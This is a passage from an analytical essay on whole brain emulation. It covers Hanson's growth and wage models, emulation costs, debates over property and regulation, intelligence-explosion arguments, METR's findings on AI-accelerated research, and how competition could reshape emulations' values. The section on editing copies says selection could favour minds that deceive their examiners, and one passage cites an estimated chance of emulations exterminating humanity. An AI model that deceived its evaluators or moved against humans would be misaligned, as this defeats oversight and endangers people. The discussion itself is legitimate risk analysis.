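where i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. While human wages are below this level, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, every worker earns w, and w falls as fast as computer prices do. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore no evidence against the argument, because the model predicts them too.

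Before machine workers appear, the economy's steady growth rate is

g = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards it is

g = (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology and n that of the human population. The formula changes because factories can now build labour, which used to grow only as fast as people had children. Hanson chose values that he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1%, n = 1.5%, and computer prices that halve every two years. Growth then rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

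The number of workers grows even faster, at g + d, or about 80% a year. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical economy that starts with a million workers, human and emulated, each earning $50,000 a year.

| Doublings of the economy | Years elapsed | Workers | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 million | $50,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 million | $29,300 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 11.6 million | $17,200 |
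| 3 | 4.6 | 39.6 million | $10,100 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 135 million | $5,900 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 461 million | $3,500 |

After five doublings, employers pay out 32 times as much in wages, but they divide it among 461 times as many workers.

Most of this depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their prices stopped falling, the second formula would give growth of 4.3%, no faster than before, and wages would level off. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips, the economy doubles about every two years.

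The switch could still be quick. In a second version of the model, computers take over one type of job at a time, starting where humans have the smallest advantage. Hanson assumes this advantage is three times as large for the job at the 75th percentile as for the one at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per human grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years.

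### Where doubling times of weeks come from

The model's doubling time of 18 months is longer than those in Hanson's other work, partly because it assumes strongly diminishing returns, so that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. When Hanson raised the exponents by a fifth, the doubling time fell to less than six months. He also tried a version in which technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. There, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 and raising the exponent on computers by the same amount was enough to make growth accelerate without limit.

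The estimates of weeks or months rest on two other arguments, one of which extrapolates from history. Growth sped up about 250-fold when farming replaced foraging and about 60-fold when industry replaced farming. Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (quoted on Econlib, 2008) that a third jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to somewhere between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, and two past transitions are a weak basis for predicting a third. A similar extrapolation that Hanson published in 1998, with a warning about its large uncertainty, gave a median forecast that the economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

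The other argument starts from the time today's factories need to produce their own weight in products. Fast factories can't speed up the whole economy much at present because they can't make workers. If they could make workers as quickly as they make machines, that limit would disappear. Hanson combines this with the historical trend to get a doubling time of a few weeks. He doesn't think emulations' speed of thought would add much to the growth rate. But a factory that has produced its own weight in goods hasn't built a second factory, let alone the mines, power stations and suppliers that a second factory needs, so the figure is closer to a lower limit on the doubling time than to a forecast.

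The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that the economy doubling every month is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it requires. He seems right about doubling times of weeks or months. But the weaker claim that growth would be several times faster than now requires only that factories can build workers and that the cost of building them keeps falling.

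### How biological humans would make a living

Wages make up about 60% of all income, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. Hanson expects that share to be even larger in an emulation economy, but emulations would earn nearly all of those wages. A human could compete only by accepting the same pay, which might be too little to buy food.

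Hanson answers that humans could live on what they own. An emulation on a subsistence wage would spend most of it on hardware, so the money would go to whoever owns the computers or lent the money to buy them. In the Extropy essay, he argued that most people would end up richer if they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and if enough of the emulations' wages went to repay those loans. *The Age of Em* describes humans as something like retirees, whose share of the world's wealth shrinks while their total wealth grows fast. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan found it bizarre that Hanson calls such people "marginalized".

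The table shows that people's incomes depend heavily on how much capital they own and how much of its returns they spend. Suppose a woman starts with $50,000 a year from work and $5,000 from investments, and reinvests enough to keep a constant share of the economy's capital. Her total income falls to about $37,000 after two doublings, returns to its original level about five years after the start, and reaches $163,000 after the fifth doubling. She can't spend all of that, because her capital has to double every 18 months to keep its share. If she spends everything her investments bring in, her capital stops growing, and after five doublings she has $8,500 a year. Someone who started with no investments has $3,500.

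Much of the world's population owns little besides the ability to work. Hanson suggested that people could trade part of their future wages for shares in investment funds, but only while buyers still expected those wages to be worth something. He thought many people would fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake. He told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that emulations might offer charity in the form of a chance to become an emulation.

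Humans might keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. If such work kept an exponent of 0.05 in the model, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would rise along with output. This result requires customers to keep spending a constant share of their fast-growing income on human service.

### Whether humans would keep their property

Shares would be useful to their human owners only if the emulations, who would do nearly all the work, continued to honour that ownership. Hanson compares humans to tall people, whom short people could all kill tonight. Short people don't do this because some of their best friends are tall, and because once one group has been robbed, any other might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore recommends letting emulations live, lend and trade under the same laws as humans,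 and warns against banishing them, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. In his book he adds that people rarely rob or kill today's retirees.

The comparison with retirees is weak in one respect, since workers accept paying pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and no emulation would expect to become a biological human. Hanson isn't sure that the peace would last. After a public debate with him, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson put a 30% chance on emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant at most 30%.

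### The debate with Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and the two argued about it by email two years later. In their exchange, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hughes objected that few people would trust their investments to make up for lost wages, or trust the people in power to protect them. He wanted a guaranteed basic income and limits on copying, and he wanted governments to slow the transition if the economy began doubling every few weeks.

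Hanson replied that he had described what would happen under light regulation without recommending it. He asked whom Hughes would tax, and for whose benefit. If each emulation is counted separately, emulations would be far poorer than humans, so taxing them to support humans would take from the poor and give to the rich. But if all the copies of one person are counted as a family, a family of a million copies might be among the richest. Hughes said he favoured redistribution from rich to poor however many copies there were of anyone, but conceded that how to count copies was a serious problem.

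Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about whether a minimum wage could work. Hanson imagined that an emulation costs $1 a year to run and that the law requires employers to pay it $100. An emulated businessman who needs 10,000 workers could hire them for $1 million a year, or run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies wouldn't report him. To stop this, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an emulation efficiently, in every country, since businesses would otherwise move to wherever wages were unregulated. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages much more than tenfold. Hughes answered that technology would make enforcement cheaper too, and that voters could decide how much surveillance they would accept. Both agreed that a wage floor would require global governance.

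Hanson's example works because he assumes emulations cost almost nothing to run. If each copy needed 20,000 of today's AI chips, the businessman would have to hide 200 million chips, about ten times as many as companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025. Limits on copying would be easiest to enforce at first and would get harder to enforce as hardware prices fell.

Hanson argues that subsistence wages would also remove most of the profit from slavery, since free workers would cost hardly more than owned ones. Giulio Prisco, a writer invited to comment on the debate, was less reassured, noting that slavery persists today despite laws against it. He thought emulations would need both laws and technical protection against illicit copying. Hanson's argument applies only after wages have fallen, so the owner of an early emulation could still profit from refusing to pay it.

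### At $40,000 an hour

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post by djbinder (2026) on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the most detailed estimate of what an emulation would cost to run. Its central estimate is $40,000 an hour to rent 20,000 chips. An hour of work would therefore cost $40,000 if the emulation ran at human speed, or $8,000 if it ran at five times human speed. That is 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional, at about $200 an hour. These figures cover only the hours worked, and the cost per working hour would triple if the emulation also spent 16 hours a day resting at full speed. Hanson expects employers to avoid this expense by using copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

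At those prices the model's second phase doesn't begin. An investor who paid for a copy would lose money on nearly any job, so emulations would not multiply to do paid work and would not affect wages. The next table shows how far the cost of an emulation running at human speed would have to fall to change that. The last column assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year.

| Cost to match | Fall needed | Years at 30% a year |
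|---|---|---|
| $200 an hour, a senior professional | 200-fold | 20 |
| $20 an hour | 2,000-fold | 29 |
| $1 an hour | 40,000-fold | 40 |
| $1 a year, Hanson's example in the debate | 350 million-fold | 75 |

If emulations ran at five times human speed for the same hourly cost, that would take about six years off each row. But an emulation's cost depends mainly on memory, which has improved more slowly than processing. If Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s is right, the first human emulations might cost about as much as senior professionals and far more than most other workers. Wages would then fall first at the top of the pay scale, and decades might pass before hardware was cheap enough for emulations to undercut low-paid workers.

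A simpler model of the brain could remove that delay. If 10^15 operations per second are enough, an emulation would need one to eight chips and cost $2 to $16 an hour, which is already less than many human workers cost. If it needs the detail of level 5 on the 2008 roadmap, it would cost about $150 million an hour.

### If AI does the work first

Hanson's scenario requires emulations to arrive while human minds are still the best workers available. He explained to io9 that he expected this because AI researchers had told him their fields had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, which implied that the rest would take two to four centuries. AI has since progressed much faster, and the forecasts that Sarma and colleagues reviewed put human-level systems in the 2030s. Even with help from such systems, djbinder expects the first human emulation to take several more years,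 because people would still have to slice and scan brains, grow neurons for experiments and test the method on mice.

By then, AI systems would already have set the price of mental work. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. At current prices, an AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. An emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, which is about a million times as much. The comparison is rough because memo writing suits AI. But djbinder doubts that even a heavily compressed emulation could compete, because evolution shaped the brain under tight physical limits and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with office work.

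In that case few people would copy emulations for their labour, which would remove the main cause of the population explosion in Hanson's essay. Emulations might still become numerous if people paid to outlive their bodies or to keep the company of a particular person, but their number would then depend on what their sponsors could afford rather than on what the copies could earn.

The argument about human incomes would still hold, because the growth model doesn't depend on what kind of machine the workers in U are. Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, similarly concluded that machine intelligence in general would make growth at least ten times faster and would probably push human wages very low. People would still need to own capital and keep control of it. If the AI systems had no interests of their own, one of Hanson's objections to taxing the machines would no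 longer apply, since the tax would no longer take from the poor. His advice for AI arriving first was the same as for emulations, which was to own a wide mix of assets or, if that isn't possible, to save more.

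## Whether emulations could set off an intelligence explosion

In Hanson's model, growth speeds up because the economy gains more workers, but their minds don't improve. In an intelligence explosion, minds would also design better minds, and each round of improvement would speed up the next. The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, writing that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

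### The argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's reasoning into a form that people could attack one step at a time:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

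He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. In each premise, he also assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

Emulation strongly supports Chalmers's first premise. If the brain is a machine and people learn to emulate it, the result will behave as intelligently as a human, which is all the premise requires. Emulation gives much less support to the second premise. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems by doing so. Learning algorithms are usually extendible. Biological reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point, greater accuracy only produces a closer copy of the same person. Chalmers concludes that going further would require another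 method.

The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 improvements. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

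Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) answers that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but still couldn't have designed a computer. Thorstad is right that the example doesn't prove Chalmers's point. Whether returns diminish too fast for an intelligence explosion is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how minds are improved.

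Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers's argument does not need that assumption if some ability, such as programming, helps whoever has it to build systems with more of the same ability, and if other important abilities increase along with it.

### Thinking faster

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists what a mind on a computer could do that a human can't. It could run on faster or larger hardware, improve its own algorithms, add new mental modules, edit its motivation, copy itself and share skills with its copies. An emulation could be copied or moved to a faster machine without anyone understanding how it works, but improving its algorithms or adding modules would require either that understanding or a great deal of trial and error.

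Sotala notes that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking each year. The AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of a "speed explosion", in which researchers running on faster computers develop the next generation of computers sooner. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research. Once the researchers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The series adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite.

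Physics rules out infinite speed, and ordinary delays would slow the process long before it reached physical limits. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, with 18 months of each cycle spent thinking and the other six spent building and testing chips. Emulations that think five times as fast as humans would cut the cycle to 9.6 months. Infinitely fast emulations would still need six months, so computers would double in speed twice a year, which is extremely fast but not an explosion.

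Emulations would also be limited to roughly five times human speed on current chips. To raise that limit, designers would have to improve both the chips and the connections between them. Until they did, faster thinking would boost research once, without setting off further boosts.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, questions whether a speed explosion would make anyone more intelligent, and argues that nobody inside or outside a virtual society would observe a rise in intelligence. If the society and its surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. People outside see activity too fast to follow. For a while they could record it and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind.

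This is a good reason to distinguish speed from intelligence, but it should do little to reassure people outside the virtual society. If a government took a year to debate a new technology, emulations running at the current speed limit would have five years to develop the next one. Hutter himself thinks biological humans would be in danger if the virtual society also expanded outward and turned more and more matter into computers, because they would compete with it for resources.

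### Adding researchers

An owner who wanted more researchers could copy the best scientist available. But a thousand copies of one scientist would start with the same ideas and blind spots, so they would probably achieve less than a thousand equally able people with different training.

Hutter points out that adding minds leaves each individual as intelligent as before. A larger society can produce more inventions per year, and might be considered more intelligent as a whole. He finds it far from obvious that the society's intelligence would keep rising without limit as it grows, because involving more people in a decision doesn't reliably improve it.

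All the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have run only 400 to 1,600 emulated researchers. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so assigning all the emulations to that field would have multiplied its workforce by two to four, or by five to 17 if they ran at five times human speed. Renting the chips would cost about $280 billion a year, enough to hire 700,000 senior professionals at $200 an hour.

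The comparison would change greatly if the first emulations arrived in the late 2040s and the AI industry had enough hardware by then to run a million of them. Copying would then give emulation research 2,000 times its present workforce.

### Editing copies by trial and error

An emulation could try to become more intelligent by experimenting on itself. Sotala describes a mind that makes thousands or millions of copies of itself, changes each one differently, tests them over a long period and deletes those that turn out no better. The changes might imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. An evolutionary algorithm could run the procedure automatically, without any theory of how the brain works, by making random changes, scoring the results, copying the winners and repeating the process.

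The method can succeed even if most edits do harm. Suppose a random edit lowers ability by one point on average, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 100 edited copies would be 1.5 points better than the original, and the best of 1,000 would be 2.2 points better. If luck affects test scores as much as the edits do, the top scorer out of 1,000 would be only 1.3 points better on average, because some of its high score would be due to luck.

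This example assumes that a useful edit is no harder to find than an extreme draw from a bell curve, but useful edits to the brain may be harder to find. The brain wasn't designed with parts that can be replaced separately. One synapse can contribute to many memories and skills, and even well-understood drugs can have unwanted effects. Benzodiazepines, for example, relieve anxiety but also impair the formation of new memories. Sotala notes that larger brains go with somewhat higher intelligence within humans and across species, which suggests that extra neurons could help. But those brains developed with their extra neurons, and nobody knows how to add neurons to an adult's brain and make them useful.

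Testing would be expensive too. Running 1,000 copies for a month at $40,000 an hour each would cost about $29 billion and occupy 10 to 40 million chips. A month is also a short trial for an edit, since its harm might appear only after years. At five times human speed, a trial lasting five years for the emulations would take a year.

Selection would also put the emulation's values at risk. The test measures ability, so an edit that raises the score will survive even if it makes the copy less compassionate or better at deceiving its examiners. After enough rounds, the copies might be intelligent enough to improve themselves without changing their values, but their values might already have changed. Since the process begins with a human being, it could end with a powerful mind that has kept some human values and lost others. Such a mind might be much better than one with no human values, or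 it might be worse, because humans are capable of cruelty.

Long pauses between rounds would give the improved copies time to make the procedure safer. The experimenters could also stop after a few rounds and let modestly enhanced copies continue the research by ordinary means. Either precaution fails if a rival with the same technology keeps going. The people involved may also be incautious, since the first volunteers would have to accept a scan that destroys their brains, and anyone who runs selection on copies of themselves must be willing to create and delete many damaged copies. Market competition could change emulations' values even without such experiments.

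### Designing a different kind of AI

Emulations could also build a separate AI instead of improving their own minds. Chalmers thinks emulation would greatly help researchers find an extendible method, because emulated scientists could work faster or in large groups, and because brain models might reveal principles that other systems could use. The resulting AI would then carry out the later rounds of improvement.

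The route that requires the least of emulations is for them to do AI research, as humans already do. The systems they built would not have to resemble a human brain. Sotala mentions Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive the structure of computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects.

However, AI developers are already following this route without emulations. If they reach human-level AI first, as most forecasts suggest, emulated researchers will join the work late and cost far more than the AI systems already doing it.

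### When growth accelerates and when it fades

A simple equation shows what it would take for emulated researchers to sustain an explosion. Let S be the efficiency of emulation software, measured by how many emulations a fixed stock of chips can run compared with the number at the start. If the chips could run N emulations at first, and all of them do research, the number of researchers is

R = N · S

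and efficiency grows at the rate

S′/S = k · R^λ / S^β

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Putting the first equation into the second gives

S′/S = k · N^λ · S^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty, and growth accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

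A reasonable starting point for λ comes from AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. The table sets λ at 0.55, holds compute fixed and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

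| β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 months | 1 month | 3.9 years |
| 0.55 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.95 | 3 years | 12 years | 47 years |

Nobody has measured β for emulation software, but Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns gives a value for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates a system's rate of progress by dividing the effort applied to improving it by its resistance to improvement. He obtained explosive growth by supposing that resistance falls as intelligence rises, and he supported this by assuming that roughly constant effort had produced the steady progress in chips. Thorstad uses the 18-fold rise against Bostrom's argument because it contradicts that assumption.

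Yet the same figure is compatible with an explosion in the equation above. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the last. If the number of researchers had doubled whenever chips did, as a population of emulations could, progress would have accelerated. With λ at 0.55, the chip figures imply a β of about 0.11, close to the first row of the table. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that all the progress came from researchers, when chip makers also spent more and more on factories. Still, an explosion is possible even if ideas get much harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough.

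### How far an emulation can be compressed

The equation places no upper limit on S, but an emulation that has to remain a particular person can't keep becoming more efficient forever. The 2008 roadmap estimated that a model tracking every neuron and synapse would need about 10^18 operations per second. Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain's abilities is 10^15. The ratio is 1,000, or about ten doublings. Even on the fastest path in the table, the explosion would end after about four years, after an enormous but one-time change that would let the same chips run roughly a thousand times as many emulations.

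The limit for a faithful emulation is probably well below a thousandfold, because Carlsmith's figure is not for reproducing a particular person. Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Storing 20 bytes for each synapse takes about 40,000 chips. If programmers somehow reduced that to a single byte, which would have to record both the synapse's strength and the neurons it connects, an emulation would still fill more than 2,000 chips, a 20-fold gain, or a little over four doublings.

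Ordinary software has improved far more than this. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 43,000. The programmers could change anything as long as the answer was right, whereas programmers working on an emulation also have to preserve the way the brain reaches its answers.

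Engineers could train a smaller network to imitate an emulation's responses. Imitating the next few seconds of behaviour might take fairly little compute. But to learn how the person's beliefs and habits would change over years, the engineers might have to run the full emulation for years, and they would have trouble checking that the imitation stayed accurate. If they gave up on accuracy, they could make the network much smaller, but they would then be building neuromorphic AI, and trust in the original person would no longer be a reason to trust the result.

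Hutter reached a similar conclusion on general grounds. He thought an intelligence explosion was implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if algorithms improved. Once software gains run out, a population of emulations can grow only as fast as people or machines can build more chips.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's remaining objections apply to any process of self-improvement. He argues that explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps become instantaneous and the rest don't change, the process runs only ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

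His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

The last objection counts against any plan to make one emulation cleverer by giving it more hardware. It is weaker against copying, because twice as many chips can run twice as many researchers, even if none of them is any cleverer. The bottleneck objection applies more strongly to emulations than to most software, because better brain models depend on experiments with tissue. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin, so a faster researcher spends more of the day waiting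 for them.

Chalmers accepts that shortages of energy and other resources stop most feedback loops in nature, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of improvement. An explosion also doesn't have to continue for ever to be dangerous. A hundredfold gain might be enough, and even a tenfold gain, Thorstad's limit, would be a drastic change if it happened within a few years.

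Hutter raises the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit. Perfect play in noughts and crosses can't be improved on, and in one formal theory of intelligence there is a best possible agent for the whole range of problems. But he sees no good argument that humans are near the limit, so it may be too high to matter.

### What AI research shows so far

No emulated researcher exists, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The most direct study of how much they speed up that work is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast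 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with considerable uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

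Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Most importantly for an intelligence explosion, METR found no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. The company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

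The result still surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to have doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling it through algorithms alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, and the number of experiments is fixed, researchers must be getting through 2² to 3² times as much work, or four to nine times. Because ideas have been getting harder to find during the acceleration, Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

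Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Fast emulations would do almost exactly that, so the same calculation gives a rough forecast for them. If every researcher at an AI company ran at five times human speed, the company's algorithms would improve about 2.2 (√5) times as fast, and overall progress would be slightly less than twice as fast. At 20,000 chips each, 1,000 such researchers would need 20 million chips, more than were operating in the world at the end of 2025.

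Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and counting that extra computing power reduces AI's share to less than half. This matters even more for emulations, which would compete with their own experiments for the same chips.

METR's assessment is good evidence that digital researchers can speed up research substantially, and that the extra labour doesn't have to face a bottleneck immediately. Much of the rest of the assessment doesn't apply to emulations. Each new AI model can be a better researcher than the last, but copying an emulated scientist only produces more of the same scientist. AI researchers can test an idea by changing a program and running it, while improving a brain model often requires more laboratory work. Developers can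 also redesign an AI system completely, without having to preserve anyone's identity.

Timing also reduces the role emulations are likely to play. Cotra and Mowshowitz both say that naively extrapolating the current acceleration leads to superintelligence or full self-improvement in about a year, though neither treats this as certain. If anything like that happens, the explosion will be over before anyone has scanned a human brain. If it doesn't, the reason will probably be a shortage of experiments, hardware or easy ideas, which would also limit emulated researchers.

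### One project or the whole economy

Hanson expects rapid growth to be broad, because each firm depends on chips, energy and inventions from many others. A local explosion would require one project to improve itself faster than everyone else combined, with little outside help.

Copying and faster thinking both fit Hanson's picture, because they need large amounts of hardware that others must manufacture and that any rival can buy. The evidence from AI research is less conclusive. METR's estimate for Anthropic alone, 1.9, is higher than its estimate for all developers, 1.4, but that does not necessarily mean Anthropic's lead is growing. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could accelerate other developers, so it evidently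 believes that rivals could use its methods if they learned of them.

A local explosion is more plausible if it comes from editing emulations. An edit that made an emulation much more capable would be a set of changed numbers in a file, so its owner could apply it to every copy overnight without building new chips. Competitors might not learn what had changed unless they stole the file.

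## How competition could change what emulations value

An owner who could edit every copy overnight could change what the copies want as well as what they can do. Values could also shift without anyone planning it. If employers prefer to copy emulations with certain attitudes, those attitudes will become common and others will disappear.

### Why selection would be fast

Natural selection happens when individuals differ, pass their differences on and can't all survive. Emulations would come from different people, and their makers could add more differences by editing them. Copying an emulation would pass on everything in it, including opinions and habits acquired in adulthood, whereas children often reject their parents' values. Hardware would limit how many emulations could run.

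Sotala and Valpola (2012) explain in *Coalescing Minds* why this selection could be much stronger than anything in human evolution. In rich countries, the number of children people have depends more on how many they want than on their talents, so a leading lawyer may have none and someone on the minimum wage may have three. The number of copies of an emulation would depend much more directly on what it can earn, since an employer can buy hardware for another copy. If the best worker in a field is 0.1% better than the second best and doesn't object to being copied, every employer might choose the best one, which could then have millions of times as many copies as the second best.

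Suppose instead that emulations multiplied only in proportion to their productivity. A lineage that started as one emulation in a million, with the same 0.1% advantage, would need about 13,800 rounds of copying to make up half the population, compared with one round if every employer picks the best worker. For humans, at 25 years a generation, 13,800 generations would take about 345,000 years.

The one-round case is an upper limit, because employers can't reliably measure a difference of 0.1%, and the best worker for one firm may not suit another. Once copies of one person fill a trade, selection has no differences between people left to act on, so any further change in values has to come from edits, training or the copies' separate experiences. If AI systems do the work more cheaply and emulations depend on sponsors, selection will favour whatever traits the sponsors like.

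### Productive systems with nobody to benefit

Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) considers whether unrestrained selection could eliminate the enjoyment of jokes, music and conversation. Bostrom argues that this enjoyment evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, partly by displaying health and intelligence to possible mates and allies. Further evolution therefore may not produce richer minds, although people tend to assume it would. An employer who can test an emulation's abilities directly doesn't need such displays. If wages barely cover hardware, an emulation that spends a tenth of its time on these pleasures may be unable to pay for the computer it runs on.

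Bostrom describes two bad outcomes. In one, emulations remain complete minds but spend their lives on intense, repetitive work. In the other, they replace parts of their own minds with specialised modules that handle language, arithmetic or planning more efficiently, until nothing is left that has experiences. Production and invention could continue, but nobody would be there to benefit.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a result that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win territorial fights with them.

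Emulations could lose their leisure quite easily. An owner could save a worker's state on the morning after a holiday and start a million working days from that file, so one holiday would be enough for all of them. Removing consciousness would be much harder, because engineers would have to take a brain apart and replace its functions one by one. Engineers who could do that could probably also build AI systems that had never been people. An economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it therefore seems more likely to arise because such systems replace emulations than because emulations gradually stop being conscious.

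Emulations that own property could also keep their pleasures for a long time. Suppose wealth grows at the 45% rate in Hanson's model, and some owners spend a tenth of their returns on leisure while everyone else reinvests everything. Their share of the world's wealth halves about every 15 years, but in the first 15 years their wealth still grows about 500-fold. They lose influence long before they can no longer afford to live as they like, provided that others respect their property.

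Hanson and his critics also disagree about how inhuman the workers would be. The blogger Scott Alexander expects competition to leave them "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people absorbed in their work are still human, and cites Alexander himself, a productive writer who also works full time as a psychiatrist. Caplan predicted that emulations would be docile slaves. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that slavery has been rare in history and that docility isn't especially productive today. Hanson's evidence comes from people whose brains nobody can edit, so it applies reasonably well to the first emulations but poorly to descendants that have been edited thousands of times.

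### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour a willingness to die for the group. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members accept deletion to further the group's shared aims.

People work less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, and they produce nothing while asleep. An owner could save an emulation's state regularly, find the state in which it worked best and start a new copy from it for each short task. When the copy finished, the owner would delete it and give its hardware to the next one. For a longer job, the emulation could first study the material, and the owner could then save and copy its new state.

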